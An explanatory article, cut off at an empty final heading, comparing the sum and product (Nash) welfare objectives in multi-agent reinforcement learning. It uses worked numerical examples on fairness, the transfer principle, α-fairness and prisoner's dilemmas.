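# Adding or multiplying agents' returns: the sum and product welfare objectives in multi-agent learning

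## What are the sum and product objectives?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of programs, called agents, that learn by trial and error in an environment they share. Each agent receives its own numerical rewards over time, and its actions affect the rewards the others can get. A designer who wants the agents to do well as a group therefore has to decide how to judge a change that helps one agent and hurts another. The two most common methods are to add the agents' long-run returns (utilitarian welfare) or to multiply them (Nash welfare, after the mathematician John Nash). When all returns are positive, both the sum and the product increase whenever some agent gains and none loses, but they can rank the same two outcomes in opposite orders.

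### The game and its returns

The standard model is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game. It has n agents and a set of states, each a full description of the environment at one moment. At each time step every agent picks an action, and the list of all n actions is the joint action. The current state and joint action determine each agent's reward and the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that earlier history makes no difference once the current state and joint action are given.

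For example, two robots might collect items on a grid. The state consists of the robots' positions and the remaining items, and each robot can move, collect or wait. The designer might give one point to each robot that helped collect an item and none to a robot that didn't. A robot that starts near the best items will then tend to get more points than its partner, and each item it collects alone is no longer available to its partner.

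Rewards arrive over time, so the model needs a way to total them. The usual one is discounting: a reward t steps in the future counts for γ^t of its face value, where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 0.35, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10. The discounted total that an agent collects in one run is its return. (Some work uses the long-run average reward per step in its place.)

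A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and a joint policy, written π, is a rule for how all the agents act together. The same joint policy produces different returns from run to run because the environment, and often the policies too, involve chance. V_i(π), or V_i for short, is agent i's expected return under π, averaged over all that chance. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, use V_i as the counterpart of a player's payoff in a one-shot game. They also assume that all rewards are positive, which keeps every V_i positive. This matters when multiplying returns or taking their logarithms. For simplicity, suppose play always begins in the same state.

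Each joint policy thus yields a vector of n numbers, (V_1, …, V_n), and the set of all such vectors is the achievable set. Its shape depends partly on how well the agents can coordinate. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives an example in which two agents each choose opera or football. If both choose opera they receive 2 and 1, if both choose football they receive 1 and 2, and if they choose differently they get nothing. Agents that see the same coin toss before acting can both choose opera on heads and football on tails, which gives each an expected return of 1.5. If each tosses its own coin, they choose differently half the time, and the expected return falls to 0.75 each. With shared randomness of this kind, every point on the straight line between two achievable vectors is also achievable, so the set is convex, but without it the set can have gaps.

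One return vector Pareto-dominates another if it gives at least one agent a higher return and no agent a lower one. For example, (1.5, 1.5) dominates (0.75, 0.75). A joint policy is Pareto optimal if no achievable return vector dominates its own. This requirement is mild, because a typical game has many Pareto-optimal joint policies, including some that give one agent almost everything.

### From a list of returns to one number

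Suppose the designer must choose between two joint policies. Under the first, agent 1 earns 0.9 per step and agent 2 earns 0.1. Under the second, both earn 0.4. With γ = 0.9, the return vectors are (9, 1) and (4, 4). Agent 1 does better under the first policy and agent 2 under the second, so neither policy dominates the other and Pareto optimality does not settle the choice.

A learning algorithm improves a policy through many small changes, and it needs a way to test whether each one is an improvement. The supplementary material to *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the general form of the usual solution, which is to combine all the agents' expected returns into one real number and seek a joint policy that maximizes it. Functions that do this include the product of the returns, the smallest return, and a weighted sum in which each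 agent's weight depends on its rank from worst off to best off.

*Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) begins with a hypothetical case which suggests that the choice of function shouldn't be left to later tuning. A logistics company deploys a learning agent to maximise completed deliveries. Deliveries go up, but some customers complain that their own service has become much worse. The engineers raise the reward for deliveries to those customers' locations, and the agent then neglects other locations. The agent was doing what its objective required, because a total can go up while some of its parts go down. The paper studies a single agent that serves several users, with one component of reward for each user, but the problem of combining the components is the same as for the returns of several agents.

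The sum objective is to choose the joint policy with the largest

V_1 + V_2 + … + V_n.

The sum objective is also called utilitarian welfare, utilitarian social welfare or, often, just social welfare. Dividing the sum by the number of agents, n, gives the average return per agent, which ranks joint policies in the same order as long as n is fixed. Because expectations add, maximising the sum of returns is the same as maximising the return from a single reward, r_1 + … + r_n, given at every step. *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2026) uses this equivalence to carry over a method built for teams with one common reward.

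The product objective is to choose the joint policy with the largest

V_1 × V_2 × … × V_n,

all the returns being positive. Its usual names are Nash welfare and Nash social welfare. Usage is not uniform, and a reader will also meet "welfare" for the sum alone, with "fairness" for the product.

The product objective has two other common forms. The geometric mean is the n-th root of the product, which puts it on the scale of a single agent's return. The log form is log V_1 + … + log V_n, which equals the logarithm of the product. Both the root and the logarithm increase whenever the product increases, so for a given set of returns V_i all three forms select the same joint policy.

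| Measure | (9, 1) | (4, 4) | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 | 8 | (9, 1) |
| Product | 9 | 16 | (4, 4) |
| Geometric mean | 3 | 4 | (4, 4) |
| Log form (natural logarithms) | 2.20 | 2.77 | (4, 4) |

A move from (4, 4) to (9, 1) raises the sum but lowers the product. Agent 1 gains 5 and agent 2 loses 3, so the sum rises by 2. The product penalizes unequal returns because it depends on ratios. Agent 1's return grows by a factor of 2.25 while agent 2's shrinks to a quarter, so the product is multiplied by about 0.56 and falls from 16 to 9.

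Most work on learning agents uses "proportional fairness" to mean the log form, but strictly speaking the term refers to a slightly different test. In their work on altruism, Xu and colleagues define a return vector as proportionally fair if, for a move to any other achievable vector, the agents' percentage gains and losses add up to zero or less. On a convex achievable set, the vector that passes this test is the one with the largest product. On a non-convex set, there may be no such vector. Suppose only (9, 1) and (4, 4) are available. Moving from (4, 4) to (9, 1) gives one agent a 125% gain and the other a 75% loss, a total of plus 50%, so (4, 4) fails the test even though it has the larger product. The vector (9, 1) fails by far more. If the agents can use a shared random draw that selects the policy that yields (9, 1) with probability 4/15 and the other policy otherwise, their expected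 returns are about (5.33, 3.2), with a product of about 17.1, and this vector passes the test.

The names come from different fields. Adding utilities is the rule of utilitarian economics. The product comes from *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950), which considered two people who could gain by cooperating. Nash derived, from a few assumptions about a reasonable bargain, that they should choose the outcome with the largest product of their gains, where each gain is measured from what that person would get without cooperation. *The Nash Social Welfare Function* (Kaneko and Nakamura, 1979) turned the product into a criterion for a whole society. Proportional fairness entered engineering with *Rate control in communication networks* (Kelly, Maulloo and Tan, 1998), which used it to characterise the optimum at which its algorithms for setting transmission rates are stable.

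### Where the choice disappears

With a single agent, the sum and the product are both V_1. The two objectives also agree when many agents all receive the same reward. Every V_i then equals a common value V, so the sum is nV, the product is V^n, and maximizing V maximizes both. Garrido-Merchán points out that this is why the goal is unambiguous in research on fully cooperative agents. Nobody has to decide whose return matters more, though the agents may still find it hard to coordinate on one of several equally good joint policies.

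Zero-sum games are at the other extreme, where the agents' rewards always cancel out. The sum is zero under every joint policy, so the sum objective rates them all the same, and the product objective does not apply because the returns cannot all be positive. The comparison between adding and multiplying matters in the many games between these extremes, where the agents' interests partly overlap and partly conflict.

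### A goal for the group is not a prediction

Both objectives rank outcomes by how good they are for the whole group. They don't predict what self-interested agents would do, as the prisoner's dilemma shows. In this game, two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate they get 3 each, if both defect they get 1 each, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each agent gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither agent could gain by changing its own choice alone. The returns sum to 2 under mutual defection and 6 under mutual cooperation. Garrido-Merchán remarks that a designer who asks only that the agents reach equilibrium has implicitly chosen the lower sum.

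The product is also highest under mutual cooperation, at 9, compared with 1 under mutual defection and 0 when one agent defects alone. The two objectives therefore agree here, and both conflict with equilibrium play. In the choice between (9, 1) and (4, 4), they conflicted with each other, and the agents' incentives played no part. These two kinds of conflict are easy to confuse, especially because the equilibrium and the product are both named after Nash.

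*A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) includes negotiations in which each party pursues its own payoff turn by turn. It also computes the best agreement that a central planner could assign to everyone at once, ignoring the order of turns, separately for the sum of payoffs and for the product.

No planner assigns learning agents their behaviour, so the designer must also decide how much of the group objective to build into each agent. In the α-fair framework of Xu and colleagues, every agent maximises the same group objective. In the altruism paper by Xu and colleagues, each agent maximises the logarithm of its own return plus β times the sum of the logarithms of the other agents' returns, where the altruism weight β sets how much the others count. At β = 0 the agent is purely selfish, because maximising the logarithm of its own return also maximises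 the return itself. At β = 1 every agent maximises the log form of the product objective.

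## Why does taking logarithms penalise imbalance?

The usual short explanation is that logarithms shrink large numbers, so an agent with a very high return counts for less. That is right only if each agent's return goes through the logarithm separately. The logarithm is an increasing function, so taking the log of a finished total can't change which of two outcomes has the larger total. The returns (9, 1) add up to 10 and the returns (4, 4) to 8, and log 10 ≈ 2.30 is still larger than log 8 ≈ 2.08. A designer who scores agents by the logarithm of their summed returns is still using the sum objective. (This holds for sure outcomes. Once chance comes in, the average of a logarithm differs from the logarithm of an average.)

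The log form, which adds the logarithms of the agents' returns, puts (4, 4) ahead, as the product does. The penalty therefore comes from the multiplication, and the logarithm only rewrites the product as a sum with one term per agent. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* calculates the objective in log form, so it keeps every payoff slightly above zero. The log form is easier to analyse because each agent's contribution is a separate term.

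### What one more unit is worth

The slope of log V is 1/V, so at (9, 1) a small gain adds nine times as much to the log form when it goes to agent 2 as when it goes to agent 1. The same ratio appears in the product, which rises from 9 to 10 with an extra unit for agent 1 and from 9 to 18 with an extra unit for agent 2. Either change adds 1 to the sum objective.

A function is concave if its slope falls as its argument grows. *Fair Resource Allocation in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2024) interprets concavity as decreasing marginal utility, meaning that the more an individual already has, the less a further unit adds. In *Fair End-to-End Window-Based Congestion Control*, Mo and Walrand (2000) studied how computers should share a network's capacity. Their objective sums an increasing function of each user's transmission rate. If the function is linear, the objective grows by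 the same amount whoever gets the next unit. If it is convex, meaning its slope rises, the objective grows most when the user with the highest rate gets the next unit. Only a concave function favours the user with the lowest rate, and Mo and Walrand conclude that concavity forces fairness between users.

The logarithm is thus one of many concave functions that penalise imbalance. Others include the square root and −1/V. These functions differ in how strongly they penalise it.

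### The transfer principle

Economists have a standard test of whether a welfare measure responds to inequality, the transfer principle (also the Pigou-Dalton principle). Take some utility from a better-off agent and give the same amount to a worse-off one, without reversing their order. Welfare should rise. Suppose the two agents have returns a and b, with a smaller than b, and the amount is d. Then

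(a + d)(b − d) = ab + d(b − a − d).

The last term is positive whenever b − a > d > 0, so the product rises. Starting from (1, 9), a transfer of 2 gives (3, 7), and the product goes from 9 to 21. Other agents' returns multiply the product before and after the transfer by the same positive number, so they don't affect which is larger. The condition on d also allows a transfer so large that the two agents swap places, as long as their returns end up closer together than they began. Moulin, in *Cardinal Welfarism*, and Fan and colleagues both state the principle in this wider form.

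The same result holds for any welfare measure that adds up g(V_i) over the agents, where g is strictly concave. Let t = d/(b − a), which lies between 0 and 1. The new returns are then mixtures of the old ones: a + d = (1 − t)a + tb, and b − d = ta + (1 − t)b. The graph of a strictly concave function lies above the straight line joining any two of its points, so

g(a + d) > (1 − t)g(a) + t g(b),

g(b − d) > t g(a) + (1 − t)g(b).

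Adding the two lines gives g(a + d) + g(b − d) > g(a) + g(b).

For additive measures like this, Moulin also states the converse, that g must be concave if no such transfer lowers welfare. His counterexample is the sum of squares, which gives 50 for (5, 5), 82 for (9, 1) and 100 for (10, 0), so a designer who maximised it would want one agent to have everything.

The sum objective is the borderline case, because its g is a straight line and a transfer leaves the sum unchanged. It satisfies Moulin's version of Pigou-Dalton, which requires only that welfare not fall, but not the version used by Fan and colleagues, which requires welfare to rise. A statement that an objective "satisfies Pigou-Dalton" can therefore mean little unless the reader knows which version the writer is using.

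For a fixed total, the product is largest when all returns are equal, because if any two differ, some transfer from the larger to the smaller would raise the product. With a total of 10, the products for (9, 1), (8, 2), (7, 3), (6, 4) and (5, 5) are 9, 16, 21, 24 and 25. Moving the first unit adds 7 to the product and moving the last adds only 1, so the product objective gives little incentive to remove small inequalities.

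The geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean, and the two are equal only when all the values are equal. *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits* (Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury, 2026) applies this inequality to a learner that repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. The learner's regret is the gap between the best option's expected reward and the average of the learner's expected rewards over all rounds. Regret is at least as large when that average is the geometric mean as when it is the arithmetic mean. A learner with low regret under the geometric mean therefore also has low regret under the arithmetic mean, but the converse can fail.

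### The size of the penalty

Let A be the arithmetic mean of the returns and G their geometric mean. Each log V_i equals log A − log(A/V_i). Averaging this over the n agents gives

log G = log A − MLD, where MLD = (1/n)[log(A/V_1) + … + log(A/V_n)].

The equation is exact. For a fixed number of agents, log A depends only on the total return. The second term depends only on how each return compares with the mean, so doubling every return doesn't change it. It is the mean log deviation, a standard index of inequality. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* calls it Theil's second measure and writes it as the logarithm of A/G. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Mean Log Deviation (MLD)* describes it as a measure of income inequality that is zero when everyone has the same income. Maximising the product is therefore the same as maximising the log of the average return minus this index.

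For (9, 1) the arithmetic mean is 5 and the geometric mean is 3. The two deviations are log(5/9) ≈ −0.588 and log(5/1) ≈ 1.609, which average to 0.511. Subtracting this penalty from log 5 ≈ 1.609 leaves 1.099, which is log 3. For (4, 4) the penalty is zero, so the result is log 4 ≈ 1.386. The higher total of (9, 1) adds 0.223 relative to (4, 4), but its imbalance subtracts 0.511, so its result is 0.288 lower.

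Not every index built from logarithms reliably penalises imbalance. A comparison table in *Incorporating concepts of inequality and inequity into health benefits analysis* shows that the variance of the logarithms violates the transfer principle for transfers among the well-off, whereas the mean log deviation satisfies it. For example, if four agents have returns (1, 1, 20, 40), moving 10 units from the richest to the next richest gives (1, 1, 30, 30), which is more equal by the transfer principle. The mean log deviation falls from 1.07 to 1.04, but the variance of the logarithms rises from 2.85 to 2.89.

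The mean log deviation is also useful when the agents form teams, because it splits cleanly into inequality within groups, weighted by each group's share of the population, and inequality between groups. *Understanding Classical Decomposability of Inequality Measures* (2026) uses it as the benchmark for indices with this property. Suppose one team of two has returns (9, 1) and another has (4, 4). The index for all four agents is 0.2616, of which 0.2554 comes from inequality within the teams and 0.0062 from the difference between their averages. A designer who saw only the team averages, 5 and 4, would miss nearly the whole penalty.

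When returns are close together, a simpler formula approximates the penalty. Suppose each return is V_i = A(1 + e_i), where the deviations e_i average to zero. For small e, −log(1 + e) is about −e + e²/2, and the −e terms average to zero. The penalty is therefore about half the average of e_i², which equals c²/2, where c is the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). For (6, 4), c is 0.2, so the formula gives 0.0200, against an exact 0.0204. For (9, 1), it gives 0.32, against an exact 0.511. The penalty is roughly quadratic for small deviations, then grows faster, and has no upper limit as some agent's return approaches zero. Other measures agree with it near equality. For example, Jain's fairness index, which *FairDICE* (2025) reports for a system that learns to balance several objectives from stored data, equals 1/(1 + c²).

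The approximation also hides an asymmetry. The returns (1, 7, 7) and (3, 3, 9) have the same mean, 5, and the same variance, but their products are 49 and 81, and their mean log deviations are about 0.31 and 0.14. In this example, the penalty for one agent being far behind is more than twice the penalty for one being far ahead. The Census Bureau's page associates high values of the index especially with inequality at the high end, which is misleading here because it is low returns that can push the index up without bound.

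### When the less equal outcome wins

A large enough gain in the total can outweigh the penalty. The product is 32 for (8, 4) and 30 for (6, 5), so the less equal pair scores higher under the product objective. In the decomposition, the higher mean of (8, 4), 6 against 5.5, adds 0.087, and its extra inequality subtracts 0.055.

Economists can express such trade-offs with the "equally distributed equivalent", an idea that goes back to Anthony Atkinson's work of 1970. *Comparing Income Distributions* (2021) explains it as the level that, if everyone had it, would give the same welfare as the actual distribution. For the log form, this level is the geometric mean, so the outcome (9, 1) is exactly as good as (3, 3), even though its average return is 5 rather than 3. Craig and Sher (2026), in *Tax Salience*, use Atkinson's idea to write welfare as equality times efficiency. For (9, 1), this gives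 3 = 0.6 × 5, where 0.6 is the factor for equality and 5 is the mean. The factor is the same whenever one of two agents has nine times the other's return, so such an outcome needs a mean more than 1.67 times as high to beat an equal one.

The product is not a measure of equality. A pure inequality index rates (1, 1) above (8, 4), but the product rates (8, 4) higher because it rises whenever any agent gains and no other agent loses. Chen and Hooker (2020), in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, raise a different objection to using equality as a stand-in for fairness, namely that it gives no particular priority to those with least. An equalising transfer among millionaires can count for as much as one that helps the very poor.

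Suppose four agents have returns of 12, 8, 6 and 2. Moving 1 unit from the first agent to the second lowers the Gini coefficient, an inequality index based on the differences between all pairs of agents, from 0.286 to 0.268. Moving 1 unit from the third to the fourth lowers it by the same amount. The transfer between the two best-off agents raises the product by 3%, from 1,152 to 1,188, while the transfer between the two worst-off raises it by 25%, to 1,440. Chen and Hooker's objection is a good one against the Gini coefficient, but it largely doesn't apply to the product.

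### Percentages as the exchange rate

For small changes in returns, the log form changes by the sum of the agents' percentage changes. A 1% gain for one agent therefore offsets a 1% loss for another, whatever their returns. At (9, 1), 1% is 0.09 for agent 1 and 0.01 for agent 2, so agent 1 can lose nine times as much as agent 2 gains without lowering the log form.

This marginal rate holds only for small changes. Larger changes leave the product the same only if the factors by which the returns grow and shrink multiply to 1, so doubling one return (a 100% gain) offsets halving another (a 50% loss). If agent 2 gained a full unit at (9, 1), agent 1 could lose 4.5 units before the product fell below its original value, rather than the 9 units the marginal rate suggests.

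*Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) uses these ratios to analyse how far self-interested play falls short of the best group outcome. Under Nash welfare, it compares changes of strategy by how many times they multiply each agent's payoff, whereas analyses based on the sum would compare differences in payoff.

### The α-fair family

Mo and Walrand placed the sum and the log form in a single family, α-fairness, with one parameter. The objective is to maximise the sum over agents of

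V_i^(1−α) / (1 − α) if α ≠ 1, and log V_i if α = 1.

Each term has slope V_i^(−α). At α = 0 the slope is 1 for every agent, which gives the sum objective. At α = 1 the slope is 1/V_i, which is the slope of the logarithm, so the log replaces the general formula there, where it would divide by zero. As α grows, the agents with low returns dominate, and in the limit only the smallest return matters (with ties decided by the next smallest). Moulin derives the same family from a short list of axioms. The α-fair framework of Xu and colleagues applies these terms to learning agents' expected returns, adding a small positive constant to each return to keep the expression defined.

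Many writers use power means instead of α. The power mean of order p is the p-th root of the average of V_i^p, and with p = 1 − α it ranks outcomes exactly as the α-fair objective does. Order 1 is the arithmetic mean, the limit at order 0 is the geometric mean, and order −1 is the harmonic mean. A power mean is an equally distributed equivalent, so different values of α can be compared on the scale of a single agent's return. The table applies four power means to (9, 1). The last column shows how many units agent 1 may lose per unit gained by agent 2, for very small changes. Chen and Hooker derive this rate as the ratio of the two returns raised to the power α.

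| α | Objective | Equal return as good as (9, 1) | Loss relative to (5, 5) | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sum | 5 | 0% | 1 |
| 1 | Log form, product | 3 | 40% | 9 |
| 2 | Harmonic mean | 1.8 | 64% | 81 |
| Infinity | Minimum | 1 | 80% | No limit |

Some of these objectives penalise imbalance much more harshly than the log form. At α = 2, the harmonic mean is 5.33 for (8, 4) and 5.45 for (6, 5), so the objective favours the more equal pair, whereas the log form favours (8, 4). A weaker penalty than the logarithm's is enough to favour (4, 4) over (9, 1). The two outcomes tie at α = 0.5, where the objective adds square roots (3 + 1 = 2 + 2), and any larger α favours (4, 4).

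The effect of α depends on the environment. Mo and Walrand show that when all users share one link of a network, every strictly concave function leads to equal shares. Their second example has two links, with one long connection that uses both and two short connections that use one each. If each link has a capacity of 1 and the long connection has rate x, each short connection can have 1 − x. Maximising the sum gives the long connection nothing (x = 0), for a total rate of 2. The log form sets x at 1/3, for a total of 1.67. At α = 2, x is 0.41 and the total is 1.59. Maximising the minimum gives every connection 1/2, for a total of 1.5. Mo and Walrand note that people dispute which of these is fair, since under equal rates the long connection takes up more of the network than the others.

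*GTAlign* (2025), a method for training language-model assistants, also had to choose how to combine two scores, one for the user's welfare and one for the model's. It considered a family with the same structure as the power means and chose the geometric mean, the square root of the two scores' product, because it penalises imbalance. *GTAlign* argues that combined welfare should rise whenever one side gains and the other doesn't lose, and that it should not rise while either side is stuck at zero. These requirements contradict each other when one score stays at zero and the other rises, and in that case the geometric mean meets only the second.

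Chen and Hooker criticise the whole family because α has no apparent meaning outside the formula, which leaves a practitioner no obvious way to pick a value. The exchange rate helps somewhat, because a designer can ask how much a well-off agent should give up for a small gain to an agent with a ninth of its return. Giving up nine units per unit gained points to the logarithm, and giving up three points to α = 0.5. But the designer still has to choose the rate, and someone who would accept nine at a ratio of 9 to 1 might not accept a hundred at 100 to 1, as the logarithm requires.

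## When do the two objectives choose different joint behaviour?

Pairs such as (9, 1) and (4, 4) show how the sum and the product rank two given outcomes. A learning system can usually choose from many joint policies, so what each objective selects depends on the shape of the set of returns those policies can achieve.

### Sharing a machine

Suppose two agents share a machine that only one of them can use at a time. Agent 1 earns 3 units for each time slot in which it uses the machine, and agent 2 earns 1. If agent 1 uses the machine for a share p of the slots and agent 2 uses it for the rest, their average returns per slot are (3p, 1 − p).

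The total is 1 + 2p, which increases with p, so maximising the sum gives agent 1 every slot. The product is 3p(1 − p), which is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and largest at p = 1/2. Maximising the smaller of the two returns would make them equal, so 3p = 1 − p and p = 1/4.

| Objective | Agent 1's share of slots | Returns | Total | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | (3, 0) | 3 | 0 |
| Product | 1/2 | (1.5, 0.5) | 2 | 0.75 |
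| Minimum | 1/4 | (0.75, 0.75) | 1.5 | 0.56 |

Here the product is highest when the agents split the time equally, even though their returns then differ. The log of the product is log 3 + log p + log(1 − p), and the constant log 3 doesn't affect the best p. If a slot earned agent 1 thirty units, the product would still split the time equally, and the returns would be 15 and 0.5. This doesn't contradict the transfer principle, which concerns transfers that leave the total unchanged. On this machine, agent 1 loses three units for every unit agent 2 gains. The percentage changes balance at p = 1/2, where moving one slot in a hundred from one agent to the other raises one return by 2% and lowers the other by 2%, whatever a slot is worth to either.

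Moulin works through a version with more agents, in which several people share a room with a radio that gets five stations. Each likes exactly one station, and gets a utility of 1 while it is on and 0 otherwise. Under the sum objective, the station with the most fans plays all the time. Maximising the minimum gives each station a fifth of the time, however many fans it has. Under the product objective, each station gets time in proportion to its number of fans, as if each of n people controlled the dial for 1/n of the time.

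In a variant, two of five people each like one station that nobody else likes, and the other three each like two of the three remaining stations. Each of those three stations then has two fans, so maximising the sum means playing only those three, which leaves the first two people with nothing. Maximising the minimum gives everyone a station they like 2/7 of the time. Maximising the product means playing each of the five stations a fifth of the time, so the three people with flexible tastes hear a station they like 40% of the time and the other two 20%. The average number of people who like the station being played is 2 under the sum objective, 1.6 under the product and 1.43 under the minimum. Moulin considers the product a sensible compromise, because it gives people some reward for having flexible tastes without shutting out those who don't.

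### The geometry of the choice

With agent 1's return on the horizontal axis and agent 2's on the vertical axis, the Pareto-optimal returns form the Pareto frontier, the outer edge of the achievable set. For the shared machine, the frontier is the straight line from (0, 1) to (3, 0), with a slope of −1/3.

All points with the same sum lie on a line with a slope of −1, and the largest achievable sum is on the outermost such line that still meets the achievable set. The machine's frontier is flatter than these lines, so the outermost one meets it at the corner (3, 0). All points with the same product lie on a hyperbola, V_1 × V_2 = k, whose slope is −V_2/V_1. The outermost hyperbola that still meets the frontier touches it where the two slopes match, so V_2/V_1 = 1/3, which gives (1.5, 0.5).

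A line tangent to one of these hyperbolas touches it halfway between the two axes. The product therefore selects the midpoint of any straight frontier that runs from axis to axis, however steep the frontier is. The sum selects one end or the other, and a small change in rewards can switch it between them. If agent 1 earned 1.01 units per slot instead of 3, maximizing the sum would still give agent 1 the machine all the time, but at 0.99 units it would give agent 1 no time at all. A small error in estimating the agents' rewards can therefore reverse the whole allocation.

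The two objectives disagree less when the frontier curves outwards than when it is straight. The frontier would curve this way if each agent's first slots were its most productive. If it formed a quarter of an ellipse with the same two endpoints, maximising the sum would select about (2.85, 0.32) and maximising the product about (2.12, 0.71). The total at the product's maximum would be about 11% below the highest possible, compared with a third below on the straight frontier.

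With two agents and a convex achievable set, the product's maximum always lies between the point of equal returns and the sum's maximum, and may coincide with either. Suppose agent 1 has the higher return at the product's maximum and the frontier is smooth there. The frontier's slope at that point is −V_2/V_1, which is shallower than −1. Moving along the frontier in agent 1's favour therefore raises agent 1's return by more than it lowers agent 2's, so the sum's maximum lies in that direction and the point of equal returns lies in the other.

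Bargaining theorists disagree about whether the product is closer to the utilitarian or the egalitarian objective. Rachmilevitch divides the frontier between the utilitarian and egalitarian points into two parts and finds the product's point in the part nearer the utilitarian one. "Nearer" can't mean simple distance here, because on the shared machine the product gives the agent with the higher return half the time, which is closer to the egalitarian share of a quarter than to the utilitarian share of one. Rachmilevitch also reports an older view, from Brock (1979), that the product is egalitarian because it sets the ratio of the agents' utilities equal to the ratio of their marginal utilities. On the machine, both ratios are 3 to 1. Whether that counts as equal treatment depends on whether the designer cares about equal access to the machine or equal returns from it.

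### The proportional-fairness test

If the set of achievable return vectors is convex, the vector with the largest product is also proportionally fair, meaning that in a move to any other achievable vector, the percentage changes in the agents' returns sum to zero or less.

Let W be the vector with the largest product and V any other achievable vector. Because the set is convex, the agents can also achieve every mixture W + t(V − W) with t between 0 and 1. The slope of log W_i is 1/W_i, so as t starts to rise from 0, the log form changes at the rate

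(V_1 − W_1)/W_1 + … + (V_n − W_n)/W_n.

This is the total of the percentage changes. If it were positive, a small enough t would give a mixture with a larger product than W, which is impossible.

For the other direction, suppose W passes the test, and let V be any achievable vector. The logarithm of x never exceeds x − 1, so log(V_i/W_i) is at most (V_i − W_i)/W_i for every agent. Because W passes the test, the right-hand sides sum to zero or less. The logarithms therefore do too, so V cannot have a larger product than W. This half does not require convexity, so a vector that passes the test has the largest product on any achievable set. Only the first half can fail on a set with gaps, as it did for (4, 4) and (9, 1).

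On the shared machine, moving from (1.5, 0.5) to any other share p changes agent 1's return by a fraction

(3p − 1.5)/1.5 = 2p − 1

and agent 2's by

(1 − p − 0.5)/0.5 = 1 − 2p.

These changes add up to zero for every p. For example, giving agent 1 the machine all the time raises its return by 100% and lowers agent 2's by 100%. The equal returns (0.75, 0.75) fail the test, because moving to (1.5, 0.5) raises agent 1's return by 100% and lowers agent 2's by only 33%. The sum objective has a matching test that adds up absolute changes instead of percentages. The returns (1.5, 0.5) fail this test, because moving to (3, 0) raises agent 1's return by 1.5 and lowers agent 2's by only 0.5.

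If returns are never negative, the percentage test also guarantees each agent at least 1/n of the highest return it could get under any joint policy. Adding 1 to each agent's fractional change turns the test into the condition that V_1/W_1 + … + V_n/W_n is at most n. Since no ratio is negative, no single ratio can exceed n. On the shared machine, the agents get exactly this minimum, half of 3 and half of 1. The sum objective guarantees no such minimum and leaves agent 2 with nothing.

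### When the objectives agree

If one joint policy gives every agent its highest achievable return, no agent's return has to be traded off against another's, so both objectives select that policy's returns, even if they are very unequal. For example, both select (9, 4) if it is achievable and no joint policy gives the first agent more than 9 or the second more than 4.

The objectives can also agree when interests conflict, as long as the agents are in interchangeable positions. Suppose the achievable set is convex, and symmetric in the sense that swapping the agents' returns in any achievable vector gives another achievable vector. Averaging all the rearrangements of a vector with the largest sum then gives a vector with the same sum and equal returns, which is achievable because the set is convex. Equal returns give the largest product for a given sum, so this vector is best under both objectives.

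The sum objective, however, may not single out the equal split. If a slot on the shared machine earned 1 unit for either agent, the returns would be (p, 1 − p) and the sum would be 1 for every p, while only p = 1/2 would maximise the product. A learner trained on the sum could settle on any split, including one that gives agent 2 nothing, and still maximise its objective. If its agents ended up with equal returns, that would be due to the learning algorithm or chance, and another training run might turn out differently.

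The product leaves no such ties between return vectors on a convex set. The lecture notes *Bargaining* derive this from a property called strict quasi-concavity, which means that the points between two different vectors score higher than the worse of the two. For example, (8, 2) and (4, 4) both have a product of 16, and their midpoint, (6, 3), has a product of 18. Two different vectors therefore can't both be best. (Several joint policies may still produce the same best vector.)

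### A one-shot dilemma

The two objectives can disagree even in a symmetric game. One example is a prisoner's dilemma, played once, in which the reward for exploiting a cooperator is especially large. Mutual cooperation gives each player the reward R = 4, and mutual defection gives each the punishment P = 2. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation payoff T = 10 and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff S = 1.

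| Outcome | Payoffs | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | (4, 4) | 8 | 16 |
| One defects | (10, 1) or (1, 10) | 11 | 10 |
| Both defect | (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |

The sum is highest when one player exploits the other, and the product is highest when both cooperate. Both objectives put mutual defection last.

In general, the sum favours mutual cooperation over exploitation when 2R ≥ T + S, and the product does so when R² ≥ TS (counting ties as favourable). The first condition implies the second because the arithmetic mean of T and S is at least their geometric mean, so if R ≥ (T + S)/2, then R ≥ √(TS) and R² ≥ TS. The converse is false. In this game, R² = 16 is more than TS = 10, but 2R = 8 is less than T + S = 11. With T = 10 and S = 1, the two objectives favour different outcomes whenever R lies between about 3.16 and 5.5. This range widens as the gap between T and S grows. With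 T = 40 and S = 1, it runs from about 6.3 to 20.5.

Many definitions rule such games out. In their work on altruism, Xu and colleagues require a social dilemma to satisfy 2R > T + S, reasoning that the group should prefer mutual cooperation to one-sided defection. By the implication just proved, the product is then also higher under mutual cooperation. In the dilemmas they define, the sum and the product therefore have the same target among these outcomes, and switching between them can only change how strongly each player is drawn towards it.

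The disagreement also depends on the players choosing their actions without randomising. If a shared coin toss decides which of them defects, each expects 5.5. The sum is 11, as high as under exploitation, and the product of the expected payoffs is 30.25, well above the 16 from mutual cooperation. Shared randomisation makes the symmetric set of achievable expected payoffs convex, so the objectives agree again. Even randomising separately raises the product. If each player independently cooperates with probability 0.7, each expects 4.45, for a product of 19.8. These calculations average each player's payoff over chance before multiplying, and the order of those two steps matters just as much when players meet repeatedly and can take turns.

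### How much altruism cooperation requires

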